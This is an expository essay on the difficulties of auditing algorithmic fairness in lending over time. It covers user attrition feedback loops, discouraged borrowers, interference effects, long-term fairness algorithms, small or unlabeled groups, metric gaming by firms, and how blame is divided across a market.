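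*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) gave an early model of how the loss of users feeds back into a system. In each round, a service gains some new users and loses others it served badly. If the share of a group that leaves equals the service's error rate for that group, and 1,000 new users join each group per round, a group with a 10% error rate settles at 10,000 users and one with a 20% rate at 5,000. When the service retrains on its remaining users, it fits the larger group better, which drives away more of the smaller one.

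Groups that start out equal can become very unequal. In one simulation, two groups began with the same size and similar error rates, but after 500 rounds one of them supplied almost none of the data. Another example shows why equality can be unstable. Half the users of a service want a setting of −1 and half want +1, and the service uses the average of what its current users want. Each round, a share e^(−d²) of the users whose preferred setting is a distance d from the current one stay. At a setting of 0, both groups are equally far from what they want. But if one group gains 1% and the other loses 1%, the setting shifts towards the larger group and the imbalance grows by about 10% a round.

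*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) found that a fairness rule protects a group's share of users only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. If they leave because of errors, equal approval rates may not help. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (2026) similarly argues that, in services that match people with each other, giving everyone a fair amount of exposure keeps users only if it is the amount they need, which varies from person to person.

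An audit of application records would miss people who want credit but don't apply, and surveys show there are many of them. In early 2025, 8.5% of respondents to a New York Fed survey said they had needed credit but hadn't applied because they expected a refusal, the highest share since the survey began in 2013 (Fortune, 2025). *Discouragement in Consumer Credit Markets* (Ladeira, 2023) estimates that about 44% of such people would have been approved for a credit card. Discouragement also differs between groups. In a 2026 survey of small businesses reported by the National Bankers Association, 32% of Black-owned firms and 8% of white-owned firms that chose not to seek financing gave discouragement as the main reason.

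In *Leaning Out*, Brands and Fernandez-Mateo (2017) found that women were less likely than men to consider another job with an employer that had rejected them. An employer that rejected men and women at the same rate could therefore end up with fewer and fewer women among its applicants.

The best partial remedy is to keep counting everyone who has ever applied and find out why some left. In the example above, 40 of the original 100 people in group B have loans in both years, so the gap stays at 20 points. But some of the 30 who left may have borrowed elsewhere, moved away or stopped needing a loan. *Competing Risks* (2025) shows that treating such exits as ordinary missing data biases estimates, and that the bias differs between groups that leave for different reasons. Asking people why they left helps only if the people who answer are similar to those who don't.

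### What would have happened otherwise

The effect of a feedback loop is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. If the gap between two groups falls from 20 points to 15 over five years under a lender's rule, but would have fallen to 10 under a different rule, the lender's rule kept the gap 5 points wider. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out, nobody observes the outcomes of decisions that were not taken, so an auditor can't check them directly.

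Comparing two lending rules on the same past applicants can mislead, because each rule would have produced different applicants later. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* examines when a fairer rule that looks more expensive on past data turns out better for both the lender and the applicants. This can happen if marginal applicants from the disadvantaged group become cheaper for the lender to serve after getting a loan than after a refusal. In tests with American credit scores, rules that gave fairness only a little weight were worse for both sides than fairer ones.

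The usual way to find out what would have happened is a randomised experiment, but it can fail when one person's treatment affects other people, which statisticians call *interference*. Suppose a loan raises a shopkeeper's monthly profit by $1,000 but takes $100 from each of ten neighbouring shopkeepers. The lender gives loans to half the shopkeepers at random. Everyone loses about $500 to neighbours with loans, so borrowers end up $1,000 ahead of the others, and loans appear to work. If the lender gave everyone a loan, losses to neighbours would cancel each shopkeeper's $1,000 gain.

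Interference can also make equal treatment produce unequal results. *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization* (2026) models a person's outcome as the sum of the effects of their own treatment and their neighbours' treatment. Suppose each loan now adds $200 to each neighbour's profit, perhaps because borrowers buy from one another. Shopkeepers in group A have ten neighbours, those in group B have four, and half of each group gets a loan. The average gain is $1,500 in group A and $900 in group B, despite equal approval rates.

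A researcher could randomise whole towns so that most spillover stays within each town. This assumes that towns have little effect on each other, and it takes a large trial, because 10,000 people in 20 towns give only 20 units to compare. *COPF* (2026), a method for systems that recommend connections in a network, instead assumes that each outcome depends only on nearby decisions from the last few rounds. It would miss the effect of a refusal that lowers someone's income ten years later. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which tests how errors in data affect fairness measures, says that spillover seems likely in many applications but is hard to represent in its framework.

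With stronger assumptions about cause and effect, researchers can divide a gap between groups into parts. In *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, Lear and Zhang (2025) measure how much each group's qualifications can be expected to improve. They divide the difference between groups into a direct effect of decisions, a delayed effect, and a spurious part, which is an association that the decisions didn't cause. The accuracy of this division depends on the accuracy of the causal model.

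### How people respond to decisions

If the gap falls from 20 points to 18 in the first year, it may be falling by 2 points a year or by a tenth each year. After three years the gap would be 14 points or 14.6, a difference an auditor could hardly detect. After ten years it would be zero or 7 points.

A lender could estimate how people respond and then choose the best rule under that estimate. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes a two-stage method of this kind by Miller and colleagues. But when Rateike and colleagues estimated the effects of decisions only once, from past data, the long-run gap was seven times the target.

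Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, developed an algorithm that learns during use, without first building a model of the population. It runs in episodes with a fixed number of steps, and at each step it sets a cut-off for each group, then observes the loss and the disparity. They proved that, with high probability, the total loss beyond that of the best fair policy and the total disparity beyond the permitted limit both grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes. The average excess per episode therefore shrinks towards zero, but reducing the guaranteed average to a tenth takes a hundred times as many episodes.

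This guarantee offers little protection to the people affected while the algorithm is learning. In one of the simulations, an episode has 100 steps, so if each step were a month, an episode would last more than eight years and 100 episodes more than 800 years. In the disparity total, a very fair episode can also make up for a very unfair one, even if different people lived through them. The proof compares the algorithm in each episode with the best policy from that episode's starting point, so if an early episode leaves a group poorer, the lasting damage doesn't count against the algorithm later.

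The proof also assumes that people respond in a fixed way that has a fairly simple mathematical form. The algorithm must know the whole state of the population, including who is qualified, which selective labels hide. SELLF drops that last requirement, but it was trained for 500,000 simulated steps.

In Yin and colleagues' simulations, algorithms that planned ahead gave up some immediate reward and steered both groups towards high qualification rates. Lenders that considered only the current round let the gap between the groups grow, even when they took fairness into account. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully validate this approach without using it on real populations, which may raise ethical problems.

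### Missing traits and small groups

An auditor comparing groups has to know who belongs to which. Meehan and Park (2025), in *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, analysed more than 37 million American mortgage applications and had to treat "race not provided" as a separate category. Suppose a lender approves 240 of 400 applicants known to be in group A and 100 of 200 known to be in group B, a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender also approves 50 of another 100 applicants who didn't state their group. If those 50 were all in group A and the 50 who weren't approved were all in group B, group A's approval rate would be 24 points higher than group B's. If the reverse were true, group B's rate would be 7 points higher.

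Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a way to train a model without knowing anyone's group. It gives extra weight to the users the model serves worst, which limits how badly any group above a minimum size can do. Someone must choose that size. In a test with a text autocomplete tool, users from the minority group were more satisfied on average than they were with a model trained the ordinary way. But an auditor can't use the method to measure the gap between groups.

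Knowing everyone's group doesn't help much when one group is very small. Suppose ten people from a small group apply to a lender each year, and every applicant, in the small group or the large one, has a 50% chance of a loan. The lender fails the four-fifths rule if three or fewer of the ten get loans, which happens by chance in 17% of years. Over ten years, this fair lender has about an 85% chance of failing at least once.

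*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) reports a confidence interval and a significance test with each ratio. This would prevent many false alarms, but with ten applicants a test will miss most real gaps. Pooling ten years gives 100 decisions, but if the same ten people apply each year and always get the same answer, the auditor still has evidence about only ten people. If a fifth of those remaining leave each year, only about one of the original ten will be left after ten years.

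### Firms that respond to the measure

Once a regulator announces a measure, firms have a reason to improve the number, whether or not they treat anyone more fairly. A lender that approves 60 of 100 applicants has a 60% approval rate. If 20 of the 40 applicants it would have rejected withdraw at its staff's urging, the rate rises to 75%, although the lender makes the same 60 loans. Counting withdrawals would expose this. Meehan and Park track four points at which people drop out of the mortgage process: an incomplete application, a withdrawal, a denial, and turning down an approved loan.

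A firm can also mislead itself unintentionally. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* warns that an algorithm trained to close the gap among accepted people can learn to hide the gap in the whole population. If 60% of group A and 40% of group B would repay a loan, a lender could accept 20 people from each group and have 18 in each repay. The gap in repayment rates would then be zero among its borrowers but still 20 points in the population.

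Accuracy is also an unsafe target. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* finds that a lender's measured accuracy can improve because its applicants have become less qualified. If each of 100 applicants has a 50% chance of repaying, the lender will be wrong about roughly 50 of them, whatever it decides. If its decisions lower everyone's chance to 10%, it can refuse them all and be wrong about only 10 or so.

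Regulators can check several measures at once, including some they haven't announced. This works if a firm can't easily improve them all without treating people better. But a firm can't plan to meet a standard it doesn't know, and it may reasonably object to a penalty for missing it.

### One lender or all of them

An audit of a whole market can reach the opposite conclusion from an audit of one lender. Suppose one lender approves 80% of the people who would repay in group A and 50% in group B, while another approves 40% in group A and 80% in group B. Neither lender satisfies equal opportunity. But if everyone applies to both and the lenders decide independently, 88% of these people in group A and 90% in group B get at least one loan. A system can also be unfair when each decision-maker is fair on its own, as in the example of the students who could afford different numbers of application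 fees.

In simulations by Ray and colleagues, the gap across the market narrowed when applicants went to lenders with lower cut-offs. Some of that improvement disappeared when those lenders also charged more, which made default more likely. An auditor who counts only approvals might judge a market fair even if it leads one group into expensive loans.

When the market as a whole is unfair, there is no agreed way to divide the blame. The common test is whether the harm would have happened without a particular firm's action. Suppose two lenders both refuse a qualified woman, and either could have ended her exclusion by approving her. Under this test, each is fully responsible, so their shares add up to 200%. Now suppose she has a score of 632 and each lender's credit inquiry lowers it by 5 points. Either inquiry alone would put her below a third lender's cut-off of 630, so the harm would have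 happened without the other one, and neither lender is to blame under the test.

The Shapley value, which averages the difference each lender makes over every order in which they could act, would split the blame equally in both cases. But calculating it requires the outcome under every combination of lenders' decisions. Twenty lenders who can each approve or refuse make more than a million combinations, and only one of them happens. The Shapley value also doesn't account for whether a lender had the power or the duty to act differently, which is central to Young's account of shared responsibility.

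### Which problems more data would solve

The table ranks the problems from the easiest to solve with evidence to the hardest.

| Problem | What would help most | What would remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing traits | Access: ask applicants, or link to official records | Some people's wish not to say |
| Small groups | Data: pool records from many lenders and years | Groups too small for any test |
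| Refused applicants | Data: trial loans below the cut-off | Whether it is right to lend to someone who will probably default |
| People who leave | Access: credit registries and surveys | People who never applied anywhere |
| Firms that respond to the measure | Access: records of everyone who began an application | How much of the test to keep secret |
| The missing comparison | Access: permission to vary the rule between towns | Effects that cross towns or take decades |
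| Unknown responses | Data: many years of linked records | Responses that change during those years |
| Whose decisions count | A value judgement | Disagreement about the purpose of the audit |
| Sharing the blame | A value judgement | Disagreement about what firms owe to people they refuse |

The order partly reflects how much time and money each problem would take to address. A lender can begin trial loans next month, but collecting ten years of responses takes ten years whatever the budget. Pooling records and linking them to official data also raise privacy questions, so even the problems near the top of the table involve some value judgements. For the last two problems, better evidence could show how much each lender's decisions changed the result, but a legislature or a court would still have to decide which lenders should pay to put it right.
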